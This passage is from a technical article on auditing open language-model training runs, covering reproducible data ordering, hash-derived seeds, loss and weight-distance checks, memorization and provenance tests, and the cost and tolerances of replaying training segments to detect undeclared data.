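- For each source, a second generator shuffles the files. Its seed combines the main seed, the number of passes through that source, and a SHA-256 hash of the source's name. SHA-256 is a standard function that gives the same result on every computer.
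- A third generator shuffles the documents within each file, with the file's number added to its seed.

The program adds a separator after each document, cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens, and then assigns the windows to processors. With R processors, window m goes to the processor whose number is the remainder when m is divided by R. In the original run, which used 48 GPUs, window 100 went to processor 4. An auditor with one GPU processes all the windows of the batch in turn, but the batch contains the same text as in the original run.

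To resume mid-run, the program needs only a small record of the number of documents taken from each source, the number of passes through each, the state of the first generator, and the unfinished window. Engineering problems forced several restarts, and the full run consists of seven stretches. Each new stretch repeated some steps of the one before, and Donaghy and colleagues used hashes of the repeated steps to check that training had resumed correctly. They also trained a comparison model on the same stream with ordinary PyTorch, which shows that the stream can be used without the special arithmetic that makes the rest of Open-1B reproducible.

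Even here, the order of the data doesn't fully describe training. The program skipped ten of the 80,957 weight updates because their gradients were unusually large, but the batch schedule still counts the text for those steps as used. An auditor who applied every batch would get different weights.

### A seed computed from the data

A transcript that replays correctly can still be false if the publisher built it to end at the published weights. Choi and colleagues describe two ways to attempt this. The publisher can choose starting weights already close to the desired result, or it can create or rearrange training examples so that each batch pushes the weights in a chosen direction.

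Their defence is to take away the publisher's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order. They compute the seed s from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a cryptographic hash function, and ∘ means joining the results end to end. The publisher picks the number r, which allows several experiments on the same data. The program hashes each example, joins the hashes and r, and hashes the result to get s. Public generators then turn s into the starting weights and the data order. Anyone with the dataset can repeat the calculation.

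A dishonest publisher might design an example to push the weights in a useful direction at step 500. But adding it to the dataset changes the dataset's hash and therefore s, which changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The weights at step 500 are then no longer the ones the example was designed for. Adjusting the example to suit the new weights changes the hash again, and the weights change with it.

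The publisher can still try different values of r, but r has only 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values. Thirteen examples can be arranged in more ways than that, so for a dataset with millions of examples, trying every r would give the publisher almost no control over the order.

Choi and colleagues do not prove that the scheme is secure. Their argument about starting weights is informal, and they acknowledge that someone might one day find examples that push any model in the same direction. The scheme does not stop a publisher from mixing undeclared batches with declared ones or making small changes directly to the weights. Because the declared data still has its correct seed in both cases, an auditor also needs a separate statistical test of whether the checkpoints fit the declared order. The scheme cannot cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates the data during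 training, because the publisher would need to hash the data before it existed.

These limits are a poor reason not to derive the seed from a hash of the dataset, since hashing takes very little compute compared with training. But major releases have generally used ordinary seeds. According to EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* model card, the seed for the original Pythia models was 1234. Open-1B's was 42. Its makers hash the names of the sources, but they do not hash the text to get the seed. A familiar number such as 42 gives little reason to suspect that the publisher searched for a convenient seed, but it does not tie the order to the data. Someone could replace a document with another of the same length, and every other document would stay in its place. A publisher can't add this protection later, because the seed has to determine the order before training starts.

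### When the data disappears

An auditor may also find that the text is no longer available. In 2023, the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance had Books3, a part of the Pile containing copyrighted books, removed from the site that hosted it. By September 2025, EleutherAI's *pile* repository contained a description and a loading script but no text. Oumi (2025) warns users of its training software that the standard dataset library no longer supports such scripts from version 4.0.0 onward.

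Pythia's tokenized text has been easier to obtain than the original text, which an auditor with the tokenized files does not need. EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* still listed its 30-gigabyte files in February 2025, and its *PolyPythias* collection still included the index maps in July 2026. But EleutherAI's instructions for rebuilding the PolyPythias' data order begin with downloading and tokenizing the Pile, which can no longer be downloaded from the official repository.

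The tokenized copy has no special legal protection, since anyone can use the tokenizer to turn it back into readable text. Removing only the disputed books would also be difficult because, as Schoelkopf explained in the *Batch Viewer* thread, tokenization discarded the labels showing which part of the Pile each document came from.

If part of the training data were removed, the effect would depend on how the publisher had released the order. If the windows were already cut, as in Amber's files, the removal would leave gaps but wouldn't change the remaining windows. If an auditor had to build the windows from documents, one missing document would shift the text after it and could also change the shuffle, which depends on the number of documents. Either way, removing a large source would make an exact replay of nearly every segment impossible, because shuffling spreads the source's text across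 the whole run.

A publisher can prepare for documents going missing by recording the length and hash of each one. An auditor can then use the lengths to leave blanks of the right size and recover the surrounding windows, and use the hashes to confirm that a copy found elsewhere is genuine. Under the scheme proposed by Choi and colleagues, the auditor can also recompute the seed from the hashes, even if all the text is missing.

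Licensing can reduce the risk for new models. SwaFlow's makers note that their corpus's license lets others redistribute it with attribution. LLM360 grants rights over Amber's dataset as a whole but not over the individual texts in it, so the dataset is more exposed to complaints from authors. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* introduces a successor to the Pile, with 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text. The new corpus is safer for future publishers to use, but it cannot replace the original Pile in a replay of Pythia's training.

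## Checks that cover every checkpoint without retraining

Comparing two files of weights or measuring a model's loss on a small sample of text takes far less compute than replaying a segment of training. An auditor can therefore run both checks at every checkpoint and use the results to decide which segments to replay.

The simplest check compares the hashes of files that should be identical. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the default download of OLMo 2 1B has a different hash from the last checkpoint of the mid-training run that Ai2 names as its source (mid-training is a shorter stage after pretraining). Hashes don't show how much two files differ or why, so the other checks examine the weights and the model's losses.

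### Recomputing the published loss

Each training step computes the loss before updating the weights, so an auditor who runs the checkpoint saved after 50,000 steps on the next batch should get the loss logged for the next step. Losses vary from batch to batch, so close agreement at many checkpoints is good evidence that the weights, the text and the log come from the same training run. For Pythia, the auditor would run each of the 154 checkpoints on one batch of about 2.1 million tokens. Together these batches make up roughly 0.1 percent of the text in the full run, and a forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step.

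Rounding limits how closely the numbers can agree. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) ran identical OLMo 2 weights through two versions of the model's code. With 32-bit numbers on a CPU, the results were the same to the last bit. In BF16, the average loss on a document typically differed by 0.0002 nats per token, and by at most 0.003 across 1,121 documents. (The nat is the usual unit of loss; a model that gives the correct token a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token.) The differences almost cancelled out over the whole set, so a gap of 0.01 on a full batch would need some other explanation.

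The program may have logged something slightly different from the plain loss, such as an average over several steps or a total that includes a penalty term. The settings file may not match what the program did. In the version of Ai2's training program that Banaei and colleagues used, the file set the weight of one penalty to 0.00001, but the program used its default of 0.0001 instead.

Agreement with the log is weak evidence that a publisher is honest, because a dishonest one could run the same calculation on any set of weights and publish the results as a log. The check is better at catching mistakes, such as the old Pythia checkpoints labeled with twice the true number of steps. Liu and colleagues made this check easy for Amber by releasing metrics that line up with the checkpoints and data chunks. If a release has no usable log, the auditor can still measure the loss on held-out text (text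 kept out of training) at every checkpoint and look for sudden jumps.

### Measuring how far the weights move

The distance between two checkpoints is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. If a model had three weights and they changed by 0.01, −0.02 and 0.02, the distance would be √0.0009, or 0.03. An auditor can calculate this distance for every segment without the training data and plot the results.

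The plot has no fixed normal level, because the weights move further when the learning rate is high or the segment is long. Choi and colleagues therefore compare each segment with its neighbours. They tested the method on a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that they trained themselves with 124 million weights. In a single segment, they secretly added either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent more text that was computer code. Both additions produced a visible spike in the plot. With the smallest Pythia model, they added only 1/32 more text, and a spike was still visible when the affected segment was in the middle of training.

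A smooth plot rules out only crude edits, because a careful publisher could avoid the spike. Adding text to every segment would raise the whole plot and leave no outlier. Replacing some of the declared text with undeclared text would keep the amount of training the same. Choi and colleagues also warn that a publisher could secretly lower the learning rate for a while to shrink a large movement.

An auditor can also track the overall size of the weights with little compute. Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, measured it across the checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. The typical weight shrank steadily during training, while the gap between the largest weights and the rest widened. In Merrill's earlier work on another model, T5, the weights grew overall. An auditor therefore can't assume that the weights will grow or that they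 will shrink, and a few unusually large weights don't by themselves show that someone altered the file.

### What irregularities look like in honest runs

Long training runs rarely go smoothly, and an auditor who treated every irregularity as suspicious would accuse most honest publishers.

A restart from a full state may not be visible in the loss. The settings stored with Ai2's OLMo 2 1B checkpoints show that one mid-training run was launched twice, with the settings changing between steps 19,000 and 20,000. Banaei and colleagues found that the two sets of settings differed only in names and folders. If a run crashes and resumes from an older checkpoint, the log can contain some steps twice, and only the second set of values belongs to the released weights. A restart without the optimizer state, as in Amber, is easier to see because the loss can jump.

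Skipped text is harder to see in a log, since a program can count a batch as used even when it had no effect on the weights. In the OLMo 2 mid-training recipe, the learning rate reaches zero slightly too early, so the last 11 of the 23,852 updates change nothing, although the data order includes about 23 million tokens for them. Ai2's filter for repetitive text similarly keeps some single windows from affecting the weights. When Banaei and colleagues inserted documents into this stage, the filter blocked 43 of the inserted windows, and two documents contributed nothing to training.

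Loss spikes are common too. Merrill describes instability as a fast or slow rise in a loss that should be falling, and suspects that shrinking activations in the early layers contributed to it in OLMo. Small activations can produce large gradients and therefore large updates. A loss spike can therefore coincide with an unusually large change in the weights even when no data was secretly added, and secretly added data might look the same. Replaying the segment is the best way to tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues list studying such faults as one use of published checkpoints.

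### The memorization test

Choi and colleagues designed a test that, unlike the previous checks, shows whether the declared text produced the checkpoints. It works because a model fits text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen.

They define the memorization score M of an example d at a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text at W) − (loss on d at W)

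A positive score means that the model predicts d better than typical held-out text. That might only mean that d is easy, so the test relies mainly on the change in the score over a segment:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the checkpoints at the start and end of segment i. The following losses are invented for illustration. Example A comes from the text declared for segment i, and example B comes from the text declared for a later segment.

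| | Loss before | Loss after | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out average | 3.10 | 3.08 | | | |
| Example A | 3.30 | 3.22 | −0.20 | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Example B | 2.90 | 2.885 | +0.20 | +0.195 | −0.005 |

B has the higher score at both checkpoints because it is easy text. But its loss fell by about as much as the held-out average, so the model improved in general and learned nothing particular to B. The loss on A fell by 0.08, and only 0.02 of that is general improvement.

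Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used it to study Pythia in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. They explain that it assumes the model would have improved on the declared and held-out texts at the same average rate if it had trained on neither, though the two sets can differ in difficulty.

A single example is weak evidence, so the auditor samples many from each segment. To test the data order, Choi and colleagues calculate the change for random examples from the entire training set and take the median. They then count how many sampled examples from the segment's declared text exceed that median. If the declared order were wrong, about half would. If 65 of 100 did, that would be strong evidence for the declared order, because the probability of getting 65 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.002.

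A related calculation estimates the largest share of the declared text that the publisher could have skipped. The auditor finds the level below which the lowest tenth of the held-out changes fall, then counts how many declared examples fall below it. Skipped examples behave like held-out text, so about a tenth of them should fall below that level. If only 2 percent of all declared examples do, then at most about 20 percent (2/10) of the text was skipped. A low estimate suggests that the publisher skipped little, but a high one does not prove that it skipped anything.

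At each checkpoint, the auditor needs four sets of losses: two for the declared sample (before and after the segment), one for held-out text and one for random training text. If each sample is 1 percent of the segment's size, and measuring loss takes a third as much compute as training, the checks take 4 × 1% × 1/3, or 1.3 percent of the original run's compute. For Pythia, testing the whole run would take about as much compute as replaying two of its thousand-step segments.

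### Results on honest and false transcripts

Choi and colleagues trained their GPT-2 model for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The average score for each segment's text was highest at the checkpoint right after training on that segment, then declined gradually. The same pattern appeared when they trained for two passes through the data. It disappeared when they tested the checkpoints against a different random order, so the result depends on the order of the text as well as its content.

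They also tested published checkpoints of the Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models. A 1 percent sample of the text was enough to see it, and sometimes 0.1 percent was enough.

To simulate dishonest publishers, they constructed several false transcripts. In one, the record switched between two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, as a publisher might do to hide the second run's early data. The distance between the weights jumped at the switch. The scores also revealed it, because the later checkpoints showed no trace of text from before the switch.

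A publisher could avoid the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, each a weighted average of the two real ones. Choi and colleagues showed that a suitable choice of averages also hides any irregularity in the held-out loss. But the invented checkpoints failed the memorization test, both for GPT-2 and for the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, because no training on the declared text had produced them. The publisher could then briefly train each invented checkpoint on the declared text. Choi and colleagues expect the extra movement of the weights to reveal this, but did not test it.

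They also left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's declared text. With 1 percent samples and 20 random seeds, the estimate of skipped text consistently separated an honest segment from one with even 5 percent missing for the two larger Pythia models. For the smallest, the estimate could not rule out large omissions even when nothing was missing. They also tried checkpoints 5,000 steps apart for the 1-billion-weight model, or about 10 billion tokens per segment. The estimate for an honest segment was still only about 5 percent, so a publisher can space checkpoints fairly widely without making this check useless.

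### Where the memorization test fails

The most serious weakness is that an auditor can't measure memorization of text that the publisher never disclosed. When Choi and colleagues trained on 50 percent more text than they declared, the test missed the addition because the model had learned the declared text normally. Retraining the segment did reveal it. Their audit procedure therefore retrains every segment that fails a low-compute check, along with some chosen at random.

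The test also weakens late in training. For the smallest Pythia model, the changes for declared and held-out text were nearly the same over the last 18 checkpoints, although the 1-billion-weight model still showed a clear difference. Lesci and colleagues examined all eight Pythia sizes, using 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. They found that the effect of training on a sequence rose and fell with the learning rate, so each sequence had less effect near the end of the run.

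Banaei and colleagues measured this more directly. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B with 7,814 of their own documents inserted, and compared the result with Ai2's original run from the same seed. They chose each document by coin toss from a pair of similar documents. The effect at the next checkpoint was 0.084 nats per token for documents inserted before step 4,000, and 0.022 for those inserted after step 20,000, when the learning rate was close to zero.

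The effect also faded as training continued. On average, 68 percent of it remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, 39 percent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. These steps are the same size as Pythia's, so for most text, Pythia has a checkpoint saved while the effect is still strong. SwaFlow's checkpoints are usually 40 billion tokens apart, or about 19,000 such steps. If the effect fades at a similar rate there, much of the effect of a segment's earliest text would be gone by the next checkpoint.

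Even under ideal conditions, the test provides little evidence about any one document. If the auditor accepted false alarms on 1 percent of unseen documents, the best single threshold for the main measure identified only 3.8 percent of the documents that the model had seen once. By contrast, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection four times out of five. A publisher who skipped or replaced a handful of documents in a segment of billions of tokens would almost certainly pass the test.

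Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *CheckMIABench*, using Pythia's published data order. They tested whether six existing methods, applied to the checkpoint at step 97,000, could tell single examples used before that step from examples used after it. In models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, none did reliably better than guessing.

The design by Wang and colleagues is nevertheless useful to an auditor, because it takes held-out text from later in the same shuffled order, which the model has not yet reached. This keeps the held-out text the same kind as the declared text, which a valid comparison requires. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, 90 percent of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and the model also got better at papers it had never seen. When they compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the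 papers wrongly appeared to be training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Pythia's official held-out text has a milder form of this problem, because EleutherAI removed near-duplicates from the training text of half the models but not from the held-out text.

### Tracing a model to a training order

Models gradually forget older training text, which makes another test possible. If a model predicts text from late in a training run slightly better than text from earlier in the run, its weights probably came from that run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model descends from another. The test needs the published data order and a way to measure the suspect model's losses, but no intermediate checkpoints.

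Researchers sample text from throughout the training run and measure how well the suspect model predicts each piece. They subtract the result for an unrelated model to correct for the difficulty of the text, then calculate the rank correlation between the difference and the text's position in the data order. Because the publisher shuffled the data, a model with no connection to the run should show a correlation only by chance. Researchers can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the probability that chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one observed. The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but unmistakable over 100,000 or more samples.

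Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to 41 models that others had fine-tuned, 12 from OLMo and 29 from Pythia. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. Four of the exceptions came from the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. In three of those, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's general ability to predict text, which suggests that hiding a model's origin in this way seriously harms the model.

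The test also uncovered an apparent error in Pythia. EleutherAI's documentation describes pythia-2.8b-deduped as a model trained on the version of the Pile without near-duplicates. The p-values point to the ordinary Pile:

| Model | p-value for the ordinary order | p-value for the deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-2.8b | 5 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 (the older version) | 0.73 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
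| pythia-12b-deduped | 0.93 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

Kuditipudi and colleagues think that someone mislabelled the model. Comparing its files with those of pythia-2.8b would show whether they are copies. An auditor who relied on the documentation would replay the model on the wrong text and might conclude that EleutherAI had been dishonest. Wang and colleagues tested Pythia models against the deduplicated order, so the mislabelling alone could explain their near-chance result for the 2.8-billion-weight model. It does not affect their results for the four smaller models.

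These findings seem to conflict with the original Pythia paper, in which Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorization. But they counted only sequences that the model could continue word for word from a prompt. Few sequences meet that standard, and the count does not reflect small differences in probability. Lesci and colleagues, who also found an effect of order, suggest that the different measures explain the disagreement, which seems likely given how small the correlations are.

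A publisher can support this test without releasing all its data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the relative order of one harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles. Outsiders could then confirm the origin of a model whose other data is secret, as long as the publisher had shuffled the articles.

In an audit of a fully open release, the test can confirm that the final weights came from a run that used the published order, but it can't show that nothing else went into them. The fine-tuned models passed despite being trained on additional text, and a Pythia checkpoint still showed the order of its earlier data after 70,000 more training steps. So a model with an undeclared edit would also pass.

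## Retraining one segment between two checkpoints

Replaying a segment can reveal undeclared text that the memorization test misses, because a replay that uses only the declared text ends at different weights from the published ones. But the replayed weights differ from the published ones even when all the text was declared, so the auditor has to judge how large a difference is suspicious.

### The procedure

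To replay segment i, an auditor follows five steps:

1. Load the full state from checkpoint i − 1.
2. Rebuild the batches that the publisher declared for the segment.
3. Train on those batches in order, with the declared settings.
4. Measure the distance between the resulting weights and the published checkpoint i.
5. Divide this distance by how far the weights moved during the segment, and accept the segment if the result is within the tolerance.

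The auditor starts replaying the next segment from the published checkpoint i, not from their own result, so rounding differences build up only within a segment. If every segment passed, the auditor would have traced the final weights back to the random starting point without reproducing the whole run in one go.

The auditor should compare both the weights and the optimizer averages at the end of the segment. Otherwise a publisher could plant a false value of m in the file for checkpoint i. With Adam's default settings, m loses only a tenth of its value at each step, so the false value would push its weight in the chosen direction for tens of steps. A replay of the next segment would load the same false value and reproduce the push. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning by an outside company, and the system compares the whole state for a similar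 reason.

Outsiders have carried out the first three steps on a real release. Banaei and colleagues wanted to insert their own documents into the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, so they loaded Ai2's checkpoint with its optimizer state, rebuilt the official data order and followed the official recipe. They checked a sample of the unchanged text before training and again at each restart. Because they had replaced 0.135 percent of the tokens, the difference between their weights and Ai2's would not come only from reproduction error. But their work shows that the released files are complete enough for a replay.

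### When an input is missing

Xia and colleagues warn that saved weights alone are not enough for a replay. The effect of a gap depends on what is missing:

| Input | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Weights at full precision | The replay starts slightly off, and rounding in the end checkpoint adds to the error |
| Optimizer averages | The first updates have the wrong size and often the wrong direction |
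| Step count | The program uses the wrong learning rate and repeats Adam's correction for a fresh start |
| State of the random-number generator | Any random noise added during training differs from the original |
| Data order and position | The replay trains on the wrong text |
| Settings | Every update follows a slightly different rule |
| Similar hardware and software | Rounding differences are larger |
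| The next checkpoint | The auditor has to keep training until the one after it |

Storing weights in BF16 changes them by about 0.15 percent of their overall size. If a segment moves the weights by 5 percent of their size, rounding in the end checkpoint alone produces an error of about 0.03. FP16 keeps three more binary digits, which reduces that error to about 0.004.

A wrong step count does more damage. If the averages are intact but the program restarts its count at 1, Adam's correction for a fresh start, at default settings, multiplies m by 10 and the square root of v by about 32, so the first update is only about a third of its proper size. The learning rate would also return to its starting value, which is usually close to zero. Amber's step counts take some work to recover. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models learn to turn their internal activity into words, notes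 that Amber's checkpoints are numbered from 0 to 359 instead of by training step.

Amber's missing optimizer averages are a bigger problem. An auditor can start them at zero and rebuild them within about a hundred steps, but the remaining 600-plus steps of the segment then start from the wrong weights.

An auditor could estimate the missing averages by first replaying the previous segment, then keeping the resulting averages and restoring the published weights. This would double the computation, and the averages would still be approximate. Either way, a replay of Amber requires a wide tolerance, and a moderately large error would be poor evidence against its makers.

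The Pythia family contains an accidental example of wrong optimizer averages. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that some of the PolyPythias share starting weights and data order, although their starting weights were supposed to differ. It attributes their difference from the original Pythia-160M to a seed-specific first gradient that stayed in Adam's averages. Rounding alone would have separated the runs over 143,000 steps, so the example does not show how much harm the stray gradient did.

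### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of replaying selected segments. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models, since the real owner can produce a log of the training but a thief has only the final weights. They also hoped to check the work of strangers' computers in a shared training run.

The log contains the training settings, the weights at regular intervals, the list of examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. A verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random. In the experiments, weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps on one network and after a single step on another. The verifier then reruns the training that produced the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues reasoned that updates in honest training tend to be small, while a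 forger would need a conspicuously large one to reach the stolen weights.

They argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model, and tested several forgeries that failed, but they did not prove that the scheme was secure. Other researchers soon disputed that argument. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up co-written by all seven original authors, showed that forgers could pass the check with much less computation than training requires. It also showed that a forger could influence which updates a verifier would choose to replay.

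Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of deep learning. The missing pieces include an accurate model of how hardware noise affects training and an answer to whether someone who already has the final weights can find an easier way to reach them.

These results give auditors of fully open releases a good reason to choose at least some segments at random. If a randomly chosen segment passes replay, that is still good evidence that training on the declared data leads from one checkpoint to roughly the next, although the publisher might have chosen the data to make this happen. Choi and colleagues also set a higher standard than the original proposal. Someone who steals a model gains nothing if the forgery costs more than training, but a developer who wants to hide its training data might willingly pay that much.

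### Measuring the reproduction error

Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the replayed and published weights by the average distance that each has moved from the starting checkpoint:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ½ × ( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) ]

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the published checkpoints, Ŵᵢ is the replayed one, and the double bars mean the same square-root distance as in the previous section.

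Suppose a model has two weights. In the published segment they change by 0.03 and 0.04, a distance of 0.05. In the replay they change by 0.04 and 0.03, also a distance of 0.05. The two endpoints are √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014, apart, so the error is 0.014 / 0.05, or 0.28. A perfect replay has an error of 0. The largest possible error is 2, which occurs when the replay moves in exactly the opposite direction or when the weights change in only one of the two runs.

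The division matters because the weights move much less when the learning rate is low. If the weights moved a distance of 10 in an early segment and 1 in a late one, a fixed allowance of 0.5 would be 5 percent of the first movement but half of the second. A fixed allowance would therefore let a publisher hide a proportionally much larger change near the end of the run.

Other researchers divide by different distances, so their figures are not directly comparable. Jia and colleagues divide by the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system for verifying training in scientific projects, divides by the distance the weights moved during the replay. If a publisher did no training and released the same weights twice, the error would be 1 by the *SciCheck* formula and 2 by Choi and colleagues' formula.

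### Choosing a tolerance

The auditor has to decide how large an error to accept. Imagine that honest replays have an average error of 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.004, and that a certain edit raises the average to 0.032 with the same spread. If both sets of errors follow a bell curve, the results for different tolerances are:

| Tolerance | Honest segments that fail | Edited segments that pass |
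|---|---|---|
| 0.024 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.026 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.028 | 2% | 16% |
| 0.032 | 0.1% | 50% |

At a tolerance of 0.028, an auditor who replayed all 143 segments of 1,000 steps each from an honestly reported Pythia run would expect about three false alarms. A smaller edit that raised the average error only to 0.024 would pass at that tolerance 84 percent of the time.

If a segment fails, the auditor should therefore run more replays before accusing the publisher. Choi and colleagues suggest checking whether the published checkpoint is a clear outlier among several replayed ones. If the publisher was honest, the published checkpoint should be about as far from each replay as the replays are from each other. This works best if the auditor uses several types of hardware, because replays on identical machines may agree closely with each other but not with a checkpoint that an honest publisher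 trained on a different machine.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a rule for setting the tolerance. The auditor trains a separate model, replays segments of that run, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error. For small image classifiers, the resulting tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, although every segment was only 50 steps long. The replay check still rejected 3 percent of honest runs. The tolerance depends heavily on which run the auditor uses for calibration.

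One of their simulated forgeries shows the danger of a loose tolerance. The forger trained for the first 35 steps of a segment and skipped the last 15. This gave an error of 0.58, and the forgery passed because the tolerance for that model was 0.65. The error was much larger than 0.30, the fraction of steps skipped, which fits the way weights wander during training. If each step went in an unrelated direction, skipping 30 percent of them would give an error of √0.3, or about 0.55. The models in these tests had at most 500,000 weights, so their tolerances are no guide to language models.

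A distance also reduces a huge set of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can fall within the tolerance, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. An error of 0.02 might come from harmless rounding spread over every weight or from a deliberate change to a few. An auditor can look for a deliberate change by calculating the error separately for each part of the model.

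### Detecting undeclared text

Choi and colleagues also replayed the edited segments in the added-text experiments from the previous section. They had added the text to the first, tenth or last of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments and repeated each test with four random seeds. Each segment had about 490 million declared tokens, so adding 50 percent more web text meant about 246 million extra tokens, and adding 5 percent more as computer code meant about 25 million.

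Spikes in the plot of weight movement would have shown an auditor which segment to replay. In both cases, replaying the segment on the declared text produced a checkpoint farther from the reported one than repeated honest runs were from each other. Although there was little code, it was probably easy to detect because it differed so much from the web text that it moved the weights in unusual directions.

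For the smallest Pythia model, the 1/32 of extra text came to about 65 million tokens in a segment of 2.1 billion. The researchers edited the first, 72nd or last segment, with five seeds, and could again use replay to distinguish the additions from honest training.

The results are encouraging, but the smallest addition of ordinary text was about 3 percent of a segment, and a publisher who wanted to plant a backdoor might need far less. The simulated publisher and auditor also used the same type of GPU. On different hardware, replays of an honest publisher's training would have larger errors, which could hide an addition of this size.

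Choi and colleagues did not replay segments from which the publisher had left out text. They infer from the results for added text that replay would detect a large omission. This is reasonable, because training on half as much text also produces different weights. Replay should also reveal whether a publisher had secretly lowered the learning rate to flatten the movement plot, since the auditor would train at the declared rate.

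When a replay fails, the auditor learns only that some part of the declared account does not match. Undeclared text, a misreported setting and a mislabelled checkpoint can each produce a large error. Before starting a long replay, the auditor can rule out many innocent mistakes by comparing the first few losses with the published log.

### How the error grows with the length of a segment

A longer segment gives rounding differences more time to grow. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier. After a single step, the rerun's distance from the original was about 0.001 of the distance between independently trained models. After all 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and the same batches, it was 0.955. Turning on the software's deterministic options reduced the figure to 0.569, but replaying the run one pass through the data (390 steps) at a time gave a smaller error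 even without those options.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes three training runs of a model with 1 billion weights, all with the same seed, code, settings and starting weights. After one step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between runs, though the overall difference was only 2.5 millionths of the size of the weights. By step 100 it had grown to about 2 percent, both for two runs on the same machine and for runs on different machines with the same GPU model.

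That is a more than 7,000-fold increase in 99 steps. The 2 percent is relative to the total size of the weights, and it would probably be much larger relative to how far they had moved in those steps. The same study also compared a complete rerun with its original and found a cosine similarity of only 0.11 between their final weights, where identical weights would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

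Such rapid growth does not continue for the whole run. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues changed networks at different points in training, then kept training the original and changed copies on the same batches. At the start, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach clearly different solutions. This sensitivity fell rapidly within the first 2 percent of training, and halfway through only very large changes had the same effect. The distance between the copies' weights did not grow exponentially over training.

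If language models follow the same pattern, a Pythia run is most sensitive during roughly its first 2,900 steps. An auditor can replay the first segment without any optimizer state, but rounding errors probably grow fastest there, so a tolerance based on early segments would be too loose for most of the run.

The loss is a poor guide to how far two runs have separated. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared pretraining runs that differed in only one example. The difference in loss was about 0.001 at step 200, 0.00007 at step 210, and more than 0.01 near step 300. By the last step, 9,535, it was about 0.0015. Someone who measured the difference only at step 210 would have thought the runs were still almost identical.

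None of these studies measures the error over segments of different lengths in the middle of a large language model's run, which is what an auditor most needs to know. The auditor can measure it by replaying one segment twice and comparing the two replays every hundred steps. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) uses a related method, which changes the weights or the optimizer state (m or v) by as little as one part in a million, then trains the changed and unchanged copies on the same batches. An auditor could use it to find out how much an inaccurate m or v matters at a particular checkpoint.

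The error need not grow if the hardware matches and the software is deterministic. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and reproduced every bit. Donaghy and colleagues achieve exact replay with Open-1B even on different kinds of hardware, so an auditor of that model doesn't need an error tolerance.

### What a replay costs

A thousand-step segment is 1/143 of a Pythia run, or 0.7 percent, but retraining it still requires considerable computation for the largest model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. With 12 billion weights and 2.1 billion tokens, retraining the segment takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

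Training on one Amber chunk required about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations by the same calculation and took 100 minutes on 224 GPUs, or about 373 GPU-hours. At that speed, the Pythia segment would take about 400 GPU-hours, or about 50 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. At a rental price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the replay would cost about 800 dollars. Replaying all 143 segments would take roughly 57,000 GPU-hours.

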